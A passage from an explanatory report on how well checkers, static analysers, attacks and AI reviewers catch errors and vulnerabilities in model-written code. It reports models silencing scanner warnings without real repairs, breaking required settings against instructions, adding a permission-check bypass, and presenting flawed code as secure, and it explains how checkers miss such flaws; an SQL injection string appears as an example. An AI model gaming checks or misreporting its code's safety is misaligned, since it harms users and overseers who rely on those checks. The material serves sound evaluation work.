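Adding more judges also had uneven results. On GPQA, taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500 it made almost no difference, because at least six of the eight available judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Deployers therefore have to test any combination of checkers on their own questions.

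### Regenerating until the checker accepts

A deployer can have the model retry a rejected answer until the checker accepts one, instead of blocking it. This gives more users an answer but does not make accepted answers more reliable. If every attempt has the same 5 percent chance of being wrong and the checker judges each one independently, an answer accepted on the tenth attempt is as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. In the worked example, all 1,000 questions now get an answer, and the error rate among accepted answers stays at 1.3 percent, so 13 wrong answers reach users instead of 10.

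Iyengar gives the exact formula for the chance of delivering a right answer within N attempts. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the probability that the checker accepts a single attempt. Further attempts raise only the second factor, the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt.

In practice some questions are harder than others, so regeneration raises the error rate. Suppose the 50 errors all come from 100 hard questions that the model gets right half the time, while it always gets the other 900 right. The first round is the same as before, with 10 of the 770 accepted answers wrong. But hard questions make up a larger share of the questions that remain. In the second round, 5 of 169 accepted answers are wrong, or 3 percent, and in the third about 6 percent are. By the time every question has an accepted answer, 20 of the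 1,000 are wrong.

The worst case is a question that the model always gets wrong. A checker with 80 percent recall will probably reject the first answer, but it has an 89 percent chance of accepting a wrong one within ten attempts. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the general result that, with a checker that never rejects a right answer, the probability that an accepted answer is wrong does not depend on the number of attempts and rises as the model's ability on the problem falls.

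Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed this effect in code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming exercises with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests to the same exercises. The researchers used the original tests as the checker and the extended tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. They collected at least 200 programs per exercise from each model on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that also cut off their decimals passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

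The share of accepted programs that failed the extended tests was larger for weaker models. For several models, it was so large that even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of GPT-4o's first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts, counting 1 point for each correct program accepted and subtracting a penalty for each wrong one. They did not subtract anything for computing time. The best number was often below ten, and with a penalty of 4 points it was at most five for all four models in that comparison. For some other models, errors increased more slowly with further attempts, and many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

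Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why the best number of attempts is so small. The model is right 87 percent of the time on the 58 percent of exercises they class as easy, and 13 percent of the time on the rest, which they class as hard. The tests reject 75 percent of wrong programs and no correct ones. These figures imply that 16 percent of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, 42 percent on the second and 58 percent on the third, so from the third attempt on, a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right.

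These models are now old, and much of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, so the percentages will not apply to current models and better tests. But *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found the same pattern when it compared automatic with manual grading of mathematical solutions. The automatic grader accepted flawed solutions no matter how many attempts the models had, and did so more often on harder benchmarks.

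Regeneration can reduce errors if the checker gives a score and the deployer raises the threshold for acceptance. Suppose a model is right half the time. A lenient threshold passes 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, so 20 percent of accepted answers are wrong and the model needs two attempts on average to produce one. A strict threshold might pass 10 percent of right answers and 0.5 percent of wrong ones. Then fewer than 5 percent of accepted answers are wrong, but each takes about 19 attempts on average.

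The improvement stops when tightening the threshold further removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that you generally cannot find that limit from trials with few attempts. In their experiments with school mathematics problems, a small and a large model did equally well as checkers when few attempts were allowed, but their results diverged as the number of attempts grew.

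### A better model can lower the checker's recall

A checker's recall depends on the errors it has to find, so a deployer has to measure it again after changing the model it checks. When Iyengar repeated the HumanEval comparison, the original tests accepted 1.5 percent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. Their recall was therefore 98.5 percent for Vicuna-7B and 69 percent for GPT-4o.

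This is compatible with the finding that a larger share of weaker models' accepted programs is wrong, because weaker models write far more wrong programs. If the weak model were right 10 percent of the time and the strong one 90 percent, about 12 percent of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, compared with about 3 percent of the strong model's.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests an explanation. Weak models more often make obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, which checkers reject easily. A stronger model's remaining errors are more often subtle. The decline can be steep. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such measurements, reports that one checker's recall fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model it was checking got stronger.

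If a checker gives scores, resetting its threshold for each model may stop it from accepting more wrong answers from a larger model. This isn't possible with a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests, which has no threshold to adjust. Of 19 score-giving checkers that Iyengar examined, 16 accepted wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B more often than from the smaller 8B version. With the threshold set to accept 90 percent of each model's right answers, only nine did, about what chance would produce.

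### When not to deploy

Whether the remaining error rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a sound answer is worth 1 unit, a wrong answer that reaches the user does L units of harm, and a blocked answer is worth nothing. In the worked example, the model's net value is 950 − 50L without a checker and 760 − 10L with the independent one. The checker is worth having only if L is above 4.75, because below that the 190 sound answers it blocks are worth more than the harm it prevents by stopping 40 errors. If L is above 76, even the checked model does more harm than good, and the deployer should not use it. With the checker that shares the model's mistakes, that limit falls to about 25.

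Blocking sound answers can do considerable harm. Iyengar examined an AI agent that repaired real software, with a language model scoring its repairs. When the agent had only one attempt per problem, discarding every repair that scored below 0.5 cut the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent. But missing an error can easily do more harm than blocking a sound answer. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that when a wrong program did ten times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts for almost every model was zero.

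A wrong dose or a leak of every customer's invoices can do far more than ten times as much harm as a sound answer does good. If it does a thousand times as much, the error rate among accepted answers has to be below about one in a thousand. To show that with 95 percent confidence, a competent reviewer would have to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors.

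## Static analysis of generated code

Companies scanned code for weaknesses automatically long before language models wrote any, so anyone deploying a coding model can usually start with an existing checker. Three static analysers recur in the research: Bandit, which reads only Python; Semgrep, which handles more than 30 languages according to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026); and CodeQL, which GitHub maintains. Meta has also released CodeShield, a tool made specifically to filter insecure code out of language models' output. *LLM-CSEC* (Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan, 2025) used it alongside CodeQL.

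### From source code to a warning

Suppose a model writes a page on which a company's staff look up invoices by the buyer's name. The central lines, in Python, are these:

```
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE buyer = '" + name + "'"
rows = db.execute(query)
```

The first line takes the name from the web request, the second pastes it into an SQL database command, and the third runs the command. Somebody who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name changes the command so that its condition is true for every row, and the page returns every invoice. This is an SQL injection, listed as CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard list of types of software weakness.

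An analyser first *parses* the code, which means turning the text into a tree that records its structure, so spacing and comments no longer matter. In the tree, the second line is an assignment whose right-hand side joins three pieces of text, and the middle piece is the variable `name`.

The analyser then compares the tree with its pattern rules. Each rule describes a dangerous construction and usually carries a CWE number. Bandit's rule B608, which *SecDrift* (2026) uses to count SQL injections, matches SQL commands that a program assembles from pieces, so Bandit reports the second line. It would also report the line if `name` came from a fixed list in the program, which would be a false alarm because no attacker could change `name`.

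Some tools reduce such false alarms by tracing where data comes from, a method called *taint analysis*. Their rules list *sources*, where untrusted data enters; *sinks*, where it can do damage; and *sanitizers*, which make it harmless. Here the tool marks the request as untrusted, carries the mark to `name` and then to `query`, and finds `query` in a call to `execute`, which is a sink. Since the data passed through no sanitizer, the tool reports an injection and can show the path. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) explains that CodeQL stores the whole program in a database and follows data from one function into another. Because Rice's theorem rules out an exact answer for every program, analysers approximate, for example by assuming that both branches of an "if" can run.

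The fix is to write `WHERE buyer = ?` and pass the name to the database separately. The database then treats whatever the user typed as a name and never as part of the command, which removes both the flaw and the warning.

### Why no rule fires on the invoice function

The function in Example A might contain these lines:

```
number = request.args["number"]
row = db.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", [number])
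return row
```

The code parses without errors. B608 finds no SQL command built by joining strings. Taint analysis follows `number` from the request to `execute`, but it is passed there as a separate value, which the rules treat as safe. The tools correctly report no injection.

The command lacks a second condition, such as `AND customer = ?`, filled in with the logged-in customer's number. No general rule can require that condition, because nothing in the code shows that an invoice belongs to a customer. If "invoices" were replaced with "products", the same three lines would be a correct page of an online shop, and a rule that flagged every lookup without an ownership check would flag that page too.

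*ABSENTIA* (2026) explains that an injection flaw has one definition for a whole language and its libraries, whereas the rules about who may see what differ between applications. The CWE list has two entries for breaking such rules: CWE-639, where a user reaches someone else's record by changing its identifier, and CWE-862, where the program performs no permission check. Inspecting incoming requests does not help either. In an example from *BACGUARD* (2026), an attacker with a valid login asks for another user's book, and the request has exactly the same form as a legitimate one because only the database records who owns the book.

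Flaws in this family are common. According to *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), broken access control has ranked first since 2021 in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of web application risks. Bug-bounty programmes keep receiving more valid reports of flaws like the invoice one, while reports of injection decline. General-purpose analysers either cover such flaws for only one web framework or require each project to write its own rules.

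A tool can help a project that does write down its rules. In *Taint Analysis for Graph APIs Focusing on Broken Access Control* (2025), the analyser lists the paths by which one user's data could reach another. An analyst compares each path with the application's access policy, which people still have to supply, and test runs then show which suspected violations are real.

### How much vulnerable code gets through

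Measuring a scanner's recall requires an independent record of which programs are vulnerable. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, made one by hand for 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks, criticising and revising its own code along the way. Each task tests for one weakness. One trained reviewer checked every program for that weakness, and a second independently labelled one program per task. Their labels agreed closely, and a senior researcher settled the disagreements they could not resolve. The reviewers found 39 percent of the programs vulnerable.

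CodeQL caught 34 percent of the vulnerable programs, and 67 percent of the programs it flagged were vulnerable. Semgrep caught 54 percent, but only 52 percent of the programs it flagged were vulnerable.

The residual error rate, the share of passed programs that are vulnerable, is this report's own calculation from these figures. CodeQL misses 66 percent of the vulnerable programs, so vulnerable programs that pass make up 0.39 × 0.66, or 25.7 percent of the total. Its precision implies a false alarm rate of about 11 percent, so secure programs that pass make up 0.61 × 0.89, or about 54 percent. Dividing 25.7 by the sum of the two gives a residual error rate of 32 percent. The same steps give 30 percent for Semgrep. If 39 percent of a deployer's programs were vulnerable and it shipped only those the scanner passed, about 30 percent of the shipped programs would still be vulnerable.

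Firouzi and Ghafari also give figures for the programs that both tools flagged, which readers can use to work out the effect of rejecting any program that either tool flags.

| Programs rejected | Recall | False alarm rate | Still vulnerable among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Flagged by CodeQL | 34% | 11% | 32% |
| Flagged by Semgrep | 54% | 32% | 30% |
| Flagged by either | 58% | 37% | 30% |

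CodeQL adds almost nothing to Semgrep, which had already flagged most of the vulnerable programs that CodeQL caught. *SecDrift* found an even closer overlap between Bandit and Semgrep. Bandit flagged all 515 of the programs that at least one of the two tools flagged.

Semgrep's total is also misleading. It passed 60 percent of the programs as secure, close to the reviewers' 61 percent, but only because it had about as many false alarms as misses. Firouzi and Ghafari report that 65 percent of Semgrep's verdicts and 61 percent of CodeQL's matched the reviewers' labels, although their recall and precision figures imply roughly 63 percent for Semgrep and 68 percent for CodeQL. Calling every program secure would have matched 61 percent of the labels.

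One of their examples is a function that redirects the user to another page and should accept only addresses on the company's own site. The model's revised version checked whether the address began with the company's domain. But an attacker can write the company's domain, then an @ sign, then a hostile domain. Browsers treat everything before the @ as a user name and go to the hostile site. The model repeatedly presented this code as secure, and neither scanner flagged it. The model found and fixed the flaw when the researchers mentioned the risk of open redirects, so catching it depended on a person knowing what to ask about.

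The study covers one older model and one language, and its tasks come from collections designed to provoke weaknesses, so the 39 percent figure does not describe everyday code. The reviewers checked each program only for the weakness its task targets, so some programs they labelled secure may have other flaws, and some warnings counted here as irrelevant may have been correct.

A scanner's recall depends heavily on which weaknesses it is tested on. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit on working programs from three test collections and compared the warnings with an independent verdict on each program. On SecEvalPlus, whose tasks target common weaknesses that often have no recognisable pattern, 62 to 87 percent of the working programs failed a security test, depending on the model. The scanners flagged at most 5.6 percent of the programs that failed. On RiskyPy, which includes only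 tasks that had already set off a scanner, recall was 80 to 94 percent.

High recall on RiskyPy came with many false alarms. For programs by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the tools flagged 94 percent of the insecure ones and about 86 percent of the secure ones, the latter calculated as before. A language model labeled the programs in this collection as secure or insecure, and the two experts who checked its work agreed with each other on only 33 of 50 programs.

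The third collection, BaxBench, tests small web applications by attacking them while they run. The scanners flagged 32 percent of the exploitable applications written by the same DeepSeek model and about 36 percent of its other applications. Rejecting the flagged applications would have left the rest no safer, with 42 percent exploitable compared with 41 percent of the full set. The most common warning was about a network setting that the task required.

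### Code that passes the scan and fails under attack

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) attacked code that scanners had passed. They collected 1,355 Python programs from three sets of security-related code, some of it written by language models, and ran Bandit and Semgrep on them. At least one tool flagged 701 programs, leaving 654 without a warning.

The researchers then used GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, to check the 654 programs. The model had to look up the official CWE definition of each suspected weakness before reporting it. The researchers ran it five times on every program and kept only the suspected weaknesses reported in at least three runs. This left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 programs.

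In the last stage, the same model wrote attacks for each suspicion and ran them in a sandbox without network access. An attack on a file-reading function, for example, had to open a file outside the permitted folder; a crash did not count. Again, three of five runs had to succeed. The attacks confirmed 120 suspicions, partly confirmed 20 and failed to trigger 208, while 46 remained undecided. In all, 95 programs, or 14.5 percent of those the scanners had passed, showed some runtime evidence of being exploitable. Counting only full confirmations, the total was 83 programs, or 12.7 percent.

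The largest group of confirmed flaws was 27 programs that let an attacker use up unlimited memory or computing time. The next largest groups were predictable random numbers, which are dangerous in passwords and login tokens, and passwords stored in a form that can be cracked too quickly by guessing. Six confirmed cases were missing permission checks (CWE-862), which neither scanner had flagged in any of the 1,355 programs.

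The scanners also raised no warnings under CWE-338, one of two entries for weak random numbers, though the attacks confirmed it in 15 programs. Part of the gap comes from classification, because CWE-338 is a narrower case of CWE-330, which Bandit reported in other programs. However, these 15 programs had passed both tools.

These percentages do not measure how often clean code is exploitable in general. The researchers attacked only what the small model had flagged, so the count omits flaws it missed. On the other hand, the test sets are full of deliberately weak code. One of them, RedCode, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmations, while SecurityEval, a hand-built set of programming tasks that each target a known type of weakness, supplied 2.

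Using one model for both later stages is another weakness, because the model may confirm its own mistakes. It confirmed all 29 cases of weak random numbers it had flagged, and Pourleyli and colleagues point out that this often only requires showing that the generator is not a cryptographic one. No human expert checked the verdicts.

Scanning all 1,355 programs took 77 seconds and required no calls to a language model. Reading the programs that scanned as clean and testing the suspected flaws took nearly 29 hours and 96 million tokens, the short pieces of text that developers count to measure a model's work.

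### What scanners recognise

Scanners are best at finding weaknesses that have a characteristic form, such as a command built from user input, a call that runs text as code, Python's `pickle` loader applied to untrusted data, or an encryption algorithm known to be broken. Bandit and Semgrep both have rules for the most common of these. A rule can still miss an unusual variant, as the redirect function shows.

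Static analysis tools do badly when the danger lies in something the program omits, such as a permission check or a limit on upload size. They also miss code that looks ordinary but gets the arithmetic wrong. Blain and Noiseux (2026) studied such a case in the language C in *Broken by Default*. A program storing n whole numbers of 4 bytes each requests n × 4 bytes of memory. In 32-bit arithmetic, the product wraps round to zero at about 4.3 billion. If n is 1,073,741,825, the program receives only 4 bytes and then writes more than a billion numbers, starting in that space and running past its end.

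Their tool searches for such values with a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a formula. In a comparison on 250 generated programs, it found 90 flaws of this provable kind, mostly in C. Six established scanners together flagged 2 of the 90 programs, both because of an unrelated function in the same code, which gives a miss rate of 97.8 percent. However, Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool, and the comparison counts only flaws that the tool can prove. The example also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, and on most current computers the same line would not overflow for that value. The result shows a gap in the scanners' rules, but it is weak evidence about their recall on other weaknesses.

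### Speed, repeatability and Veracode's figures

Even with these gaps, scanning is worth doing first. It needs no test inputs and no running copy of the program, so a deployer can scan every change a model makes. Each warning identifies a line and a rule, so a reviewer knows where to start. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, Semgrep cut the ratio of vulnerable to sound programs by about a third. A company can also add its own rules, such as requiring every query on the invoices table to go through one function that checks the customer. A scanner can enforce this rule because it only has to check which function the code calls, not work out who may see what.

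A scanner also gives the same verdict on the same code every time if its version and rules don't change, which makes it convenient for tracking models over the years. The security company Veracode does this on a large scale. Its first report found flaws in 45 percent of cases across more than 100 models, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) put the average pass rate a year later at 56 percent, compared with 55 percent in the first report, although nearly all the code now had correct syntax. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68 percent of the tasks.

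Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the test, which has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages and four types of weakness. In each task, the model completes a function that it could write securely or insecurely, and the instructions don't mention security. Veracode then uses its own scanner to classify the result as secure or vulnerable. The company sells that scanner and tools for fixing the flaws it finds, so it has a commercial interest in a high failure rate.

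Code passes if Veracode's scanner raises no warning. Pass rates differ greatly by type of weakness. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives rates of 83 percent for SQL injection and 87 percent for choosing a sound encryption algorithm. The rate was 15 percent for cross-site scripting, where a page displays a visitor's input in a way that makes browsers run it as code, and 12 percent for log injection, where an attacker slips forged entries into a system's records.

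Veracode's explanation is that models have learned the obvious patterns but cannot follow data through a program. That may be right, but a scanner also raises false alarms when it does not recognise how a program cleans its input, so without labels from human reviewers nobody can tell how much of the 85 percent failure rate comes from the models. Firouzi and Ghafari's results are a reason for caution, because Semgrep's total was right even though about half of its warnings were wrong. Veracode's figures also describe bare models, without the tests, tools and reviews that a coding agent would normally have. None of the four weaknesses Veracode tested for is a missing permission check, so the invoice function would pass.

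### Letting the model repair what the scanner reports

Many developers return the scanner's warnings to the model and have it repair the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), in a review of such methods, describes a typical loop in which the model proposes several fixes for each report and continues until the scanner Bandit finds nothing. Because the same scanner guides the repairs and determines when they stop, the loop can end with no warnings while the weakness remains.

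Lunghi and colleagues used the scanner only to give the model warnings, and judged the final programs with security tests, real attacks or a language model. They compared several ways of passing on the warnings. Some revise a finished program repeatedly. Others scan after every line, and when a warning appears, the system deletes the flagged code, tells the model what was wrong and lets it continue from there.

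They tried four of these methods on three models using RiskyPy, the collection most favourable to scanners. The share of programs that worked and drew no scanner warning rose significantly in all 12 combinations, by 12 to 48 percentage points. The share that worked and were judged secure rose significantly in only 2. Both involved DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the most capable of the three models, which went from 52.5 percent to 66.2 percent with a repair loop and to 64.4 percent with line-by-line scanning. The same model reached 63.5 percent by criticising and revising its own code without a scanner, so much of the improvement may come from revising the code rather than from scanning it.

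Many warnings disappeared because the programs had stopped working. With one repair loop, the share of programs from the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B that drew warnings fell from 74 to 1.4 percent, but 52 percent of its programs were now free of warnings and broken. Other programs still worked and no longer drew the warning, but remained insecure. Lunghi and colleagues call this outcome "Silenced" and found it in 9 to 12 percent of cases with one of the line-by-line methods on RiskyPy. Some of those programs may have had a second, unrelated flaw, so this range is an upper limit for warnings that vanished without a real repair.

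Models also acted on warnings they should have ignored. The applications in BaxBench have to accept connections from other computers, and Semgrep has a rule against the setting that allows this. The models' instructions were to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, and users could no longer reach the application. Fewer attacks succeeded afterwards, partly because attackers could not reach it either. False alarms do more damage in an automatic loop than when a human developer reads them, because the developer usually ignores them.

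The loop works best when the fix is a simple replacement. For one Semgrep rule, the fix is to replace Python's standard XML reader with a hardened one. Of 99 cases in which this rule interrupted DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, line-by-line scanning led to a secure, working program in 30 and broke the program in 2. Most of the rest still triggered the warning or had been secure from the start. Removing a call that runs text as code takes more rewriting. The DeepSeek model did this without breaking anything in 21 of 33 cases, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 2 of 63 and broke the program in 23. Lunghi and colleagues recommend giving the model only warnings that have a clear local fix and don't contradict the task.

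A deployer can also set stricter conditions for accepting a repair. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is justified, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning as a false alarm. The agent accepts a repair only if the program still builds, its tests pass, the warning is gone, and no new warnings appear. These conditions catch many broken repairs, but a wrongly suppressed warning disappears from the report just as a repaired one does.

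Scanning is no more reliable at keeping out new flaws when a model repeatedly revises a program. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had models revise 24 programs through ten rounds of requests, such as adding features or improving speed. In one comparison, Semgrep scanned each new version, and the system rejected any that added warnings. Semgrep found an increase in serious flaws from the first version to the last in none of the revision sequences with this check, and in 11.5 percent of those without it. But Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the results and found an increase in hidden security problems in 20.8 percent of the sequences with the check and 12.5 percent of those without it.

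Chen and colleagues suggest that a clean scan leads the model to make larger changes. Their data do not support this, because the model changed about as many lines with the gate as without it. The two percentages correspond to 20 and 12 of 96 sequences, a difference that chance could produce. Still, the gate brought the number of problems the scanner detected to zero, with no sign that it reduced the problems the scanner missed. In one case, the model was asked for an administrator's shortcut and added a way around the permission checks, which the scanner had no rule to detect.

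Before each round, their own system identifies the security-critical parts of a program, such as permission checks and input validation, and it rejects any version that removes them. With this protection, the reviewing model found more hidden problems than at the start in only 2.1 percent of the sequences. The method depends on the original program having the right checks. The invoice function has no ownership check, and because no scanner flags it, a repair loop would return it unchanged.

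## Attacking the code and having a strong model review it

A scanner only reads code, while a *dynamic test* runs it on chosen inputs to see what it does. Code can work as intended and still be open to attack, so a deployer needs one set of inputs to check whether the program works and another to attack it.

In Example A, the first set of tests checks that the invoice function returns the customer's own invoice, and the attack checks that it refuses to return a stranger's. The function returns both, so it passes the first test and fails the second. The attack takes only a few lines of code and rarely raises a false alarm, because the function either returns the stranger's invoice or doesn't.

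The hard part is thinking of the attack, because the person or model writing it has to know that invoices have owners. Code that passes has also withstood only the attacks that were written, so a function that refuses to show a stranger invoice 1042 may still let them delete it. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes this as a built-in limit on using AI checkers and attackers to secure AI-written code, because few paths through a program are exploitable and a checker can cover only some paths.

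### The gap between working code and secure code

A function that does nothing withstands every attack, so an attack is not enough on its own. CWEval, a collection of 119 programming tasks in five languages, therefore runs both functional tests and an attack on each program. In each task, a model receives the start of a source file with a comment describing what a function should do, and writes the function. The attack targets one of 31 types of weakness. Each task also includes one sample solution that passes only the functional tests and another that passes everything, which shows that the attack can distinguish insecure code from secure code.

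Log injection is one of the 31. Suppose a function writes every message it receives into a log, one per line. If an attacker sends a message containing a line break followed by "Administrator logged in", the log gains a second line that looks genuine. Ordinary test messages would never reveal this vulnerability.

In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) used CWEval to follow seven model families through three successive releases. They compared 32 models, including flagships and the smaller, cheaper versions that companies sell alongside them. They tested 100 programs per task from each model, 380,800 in total. The instructions did not mention security.

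The main measure is the functionality-security gap, the share of programs that pass the functional tests but fail the attack, with one attempt per task. Among the newest flagship models, it ranges from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94 percent of Gemini's programs worked, about 30 percent of its working programs failed the attack. A deployer that checked only whether Gemini's code works would have that residual error rate on these tasks, although everyday code involves security-sensitive operations less often.

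In every family, the newest flagship wrote more programs that both worked and were secure than the first one did. But the gap between function and security narrows only if security improves faster. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro, both improved by about the same amount, so the gap barely changed. OpenAI's gap fell from 0.30 for GPT-4o to about 0.10 for GPT-5, then widened slightly for GPT-5.6 Sol.

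An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues found that the gap narrowed for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only downloadable family it covered. Santos de Moura and colleagues found significant narrowing in all five of their downloadable families, so deployers need not assume that downloadable models write less secure code. Choosing a smaller version of a model is riskier. The smaller model's gap did not differ significantly from the flagship's in 13 of 22 comparisons, but it was wider in eight of the other nine.

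Some newer models also reintroduced weaknesses that their predecessors had avoided. In one task, a function has to search a text for something the caller supplies. Earlier models used a plain text search, but the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated the caller's input as a regular expression, a search pattern that can take extremely long to match. An attacker who controls both the pattern and the text can tie up the program. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost none. Several weakness types were tested with only one or two tasks, so these results may not hold for other code. They are still a good reason for deployers to rerun their attacks whenever the upstream model changes, including attacks that the old model's code always withstood.

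Nearly all the models tend to write code that is vulnerable to log injection and HTTP response splitting. Both attacks work when a program fails to neutralize line breaks in a user's input. In response splitting, the program copies a line break into the header of a web response, which lets the user add their own headers or content. Only OpenAI's models did noticeably better on response splitting. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against it, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept only part of that improvement. Veracode's scanner had also failed most code for log injection. Real attacks now give a similar result, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the scanner's findings.

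The repair is a single step that removes line breaks from the input. A deployer can put that step in its own logging function and require all generated code to use that function. Safe defaults of this kind can work very well. When programs had to verify a signed login token, 73 percent of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4 percent of the Python ones. The models named the permitted algorithm in Python because the library requires it before reading a token.

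CWEval tests single functions, while BaxBench attacks complete web applications. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 31B on BaxBench in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. About 66 percent of its applications worked, but only 34 percent worked and withstood the attacks, so roughly half of the working applications were exploitable. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a better result from a smaller run, in which 26 of 28 applications worked and 17 of those were also secure. About a third of the working applications were therefore exploitable.

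### Review by a strong model

A strong model can read the code and look for flaws that nobody has written a rule or an attack for. Anthropic sells such a service, called Code Review. When a developer proposes a change, several AI agents read it together with the surrounding code, each looking for a different class of problem. According to Anthropic's documentation, the service then checks each suspected problem against the code's actual behaviour to remove false alarms. It ranks the findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. It does not block the change, but a company can write a script that does so based on the number of serious findings.

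Seeing the whole program helps a reviewer find flaws like the one in Example A. If ten other functions check who owns a record and the new one does not, the reviewer can notice the difference. A company can also give the reviewer its own rules in plain English, such as "every invoice lookup must check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer."

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, from March 2026, describes two such catches. In one, a one-line change that looked routine would have broken a live service's login system. In the other, the reviewer found an older error next to the code under review in TrueNAS, a storage system. A mismatch between data types was erasing the stored encryption keys at every synchronisation. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), a language model found three of four known flaws in web plugins, though not on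 every run. The free edition of Semgrep, with standard rules, found none of the four but reported 19 other issues in the same plugins.

A review by Anthropic's service costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. At Anthropic, the share of code changes that received substantive comments rose from 16 to 54 percent, and engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect.

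None of these figures measures recall. Engineers can mark a finding as incorrect only if the service reported it, so missed flaws aren't counted. A reviewer that found only one flaw in ten would still get a perfect score if all its findings were correct. The figure based on these marks is closer to precision, but it may overstate it because engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

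### Independent measurements of recall

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced 265 vulnerabilities in Firefox, OpenSSL and seven other projects to the changes that introduced them. For most, they confirmed the origin by running an attack that failed before the change, succeeded after it and failed again after the repair. They gave each change to eight AI models, along with its description and the project's code, without saying that it contained a vulnerability. A finding counted only if it explained the cause of the vulnerability. Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether it did, and an older Claude model agreed with nearly 97 percent of its verdicts.

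Grok 4.6 found 78.1 percent of the vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four, too close to Grok's result for the test to separate them. The weakest model, MiniMax M3, found 32.5 percent. Even with the best models, a developer who read only the first finding in each report would have learned of the flaw in about half the cases.

In 68 percent of misses, the model misdiagnosed the flaw: it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left the program using memory after it had been released. Four models reported nearly the opposite, that the program never released this memory. A developer who acted on that report could easily leave the real flaw in place.

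Blocking every change that draws a finding, whether or not the diagnosis is right, would also block most of the versions in which the flaw had been repaired. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the models reported something in a file containing the flaw for nearly 90 percent of the vulnerable changes, and in the same files for about 75 percent of the repaired versions. Some of the findings on repaired code may concern other real flaws, so 75 percent is not a false alarm rate. Still, a finding is weak evidence that the known flaw is there, so someone has to read the explanation and decide whether it is right.

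Results are similar for ordinary bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, described 71.9 percent of them in its first five comments, at an average cost of $2.97. The best score five months earlier was 47.7 percent. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was merged, but only 64.2 percent of those people found later.

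Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further tasks from two large repositories inside a company. Only 23 percent of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Finding the other bugs in the company's code required knowledge of the project, other files or the running program. The models also seldom ran the code they were reviewing. Opus 5 did so in fewer than one in ten of its steps. Attacks that the deployer runs separately can therefore add evidence that a review lacks.

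Other benchmarks give much lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the strongest reviewers detected about a third of known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1 percent. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review tools found about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The benchmarks use different bugs, different models and different rules for what counts as a match, so a deployer cannot assume any of these figures will hold for its own code.

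### Model judges compared with scanners

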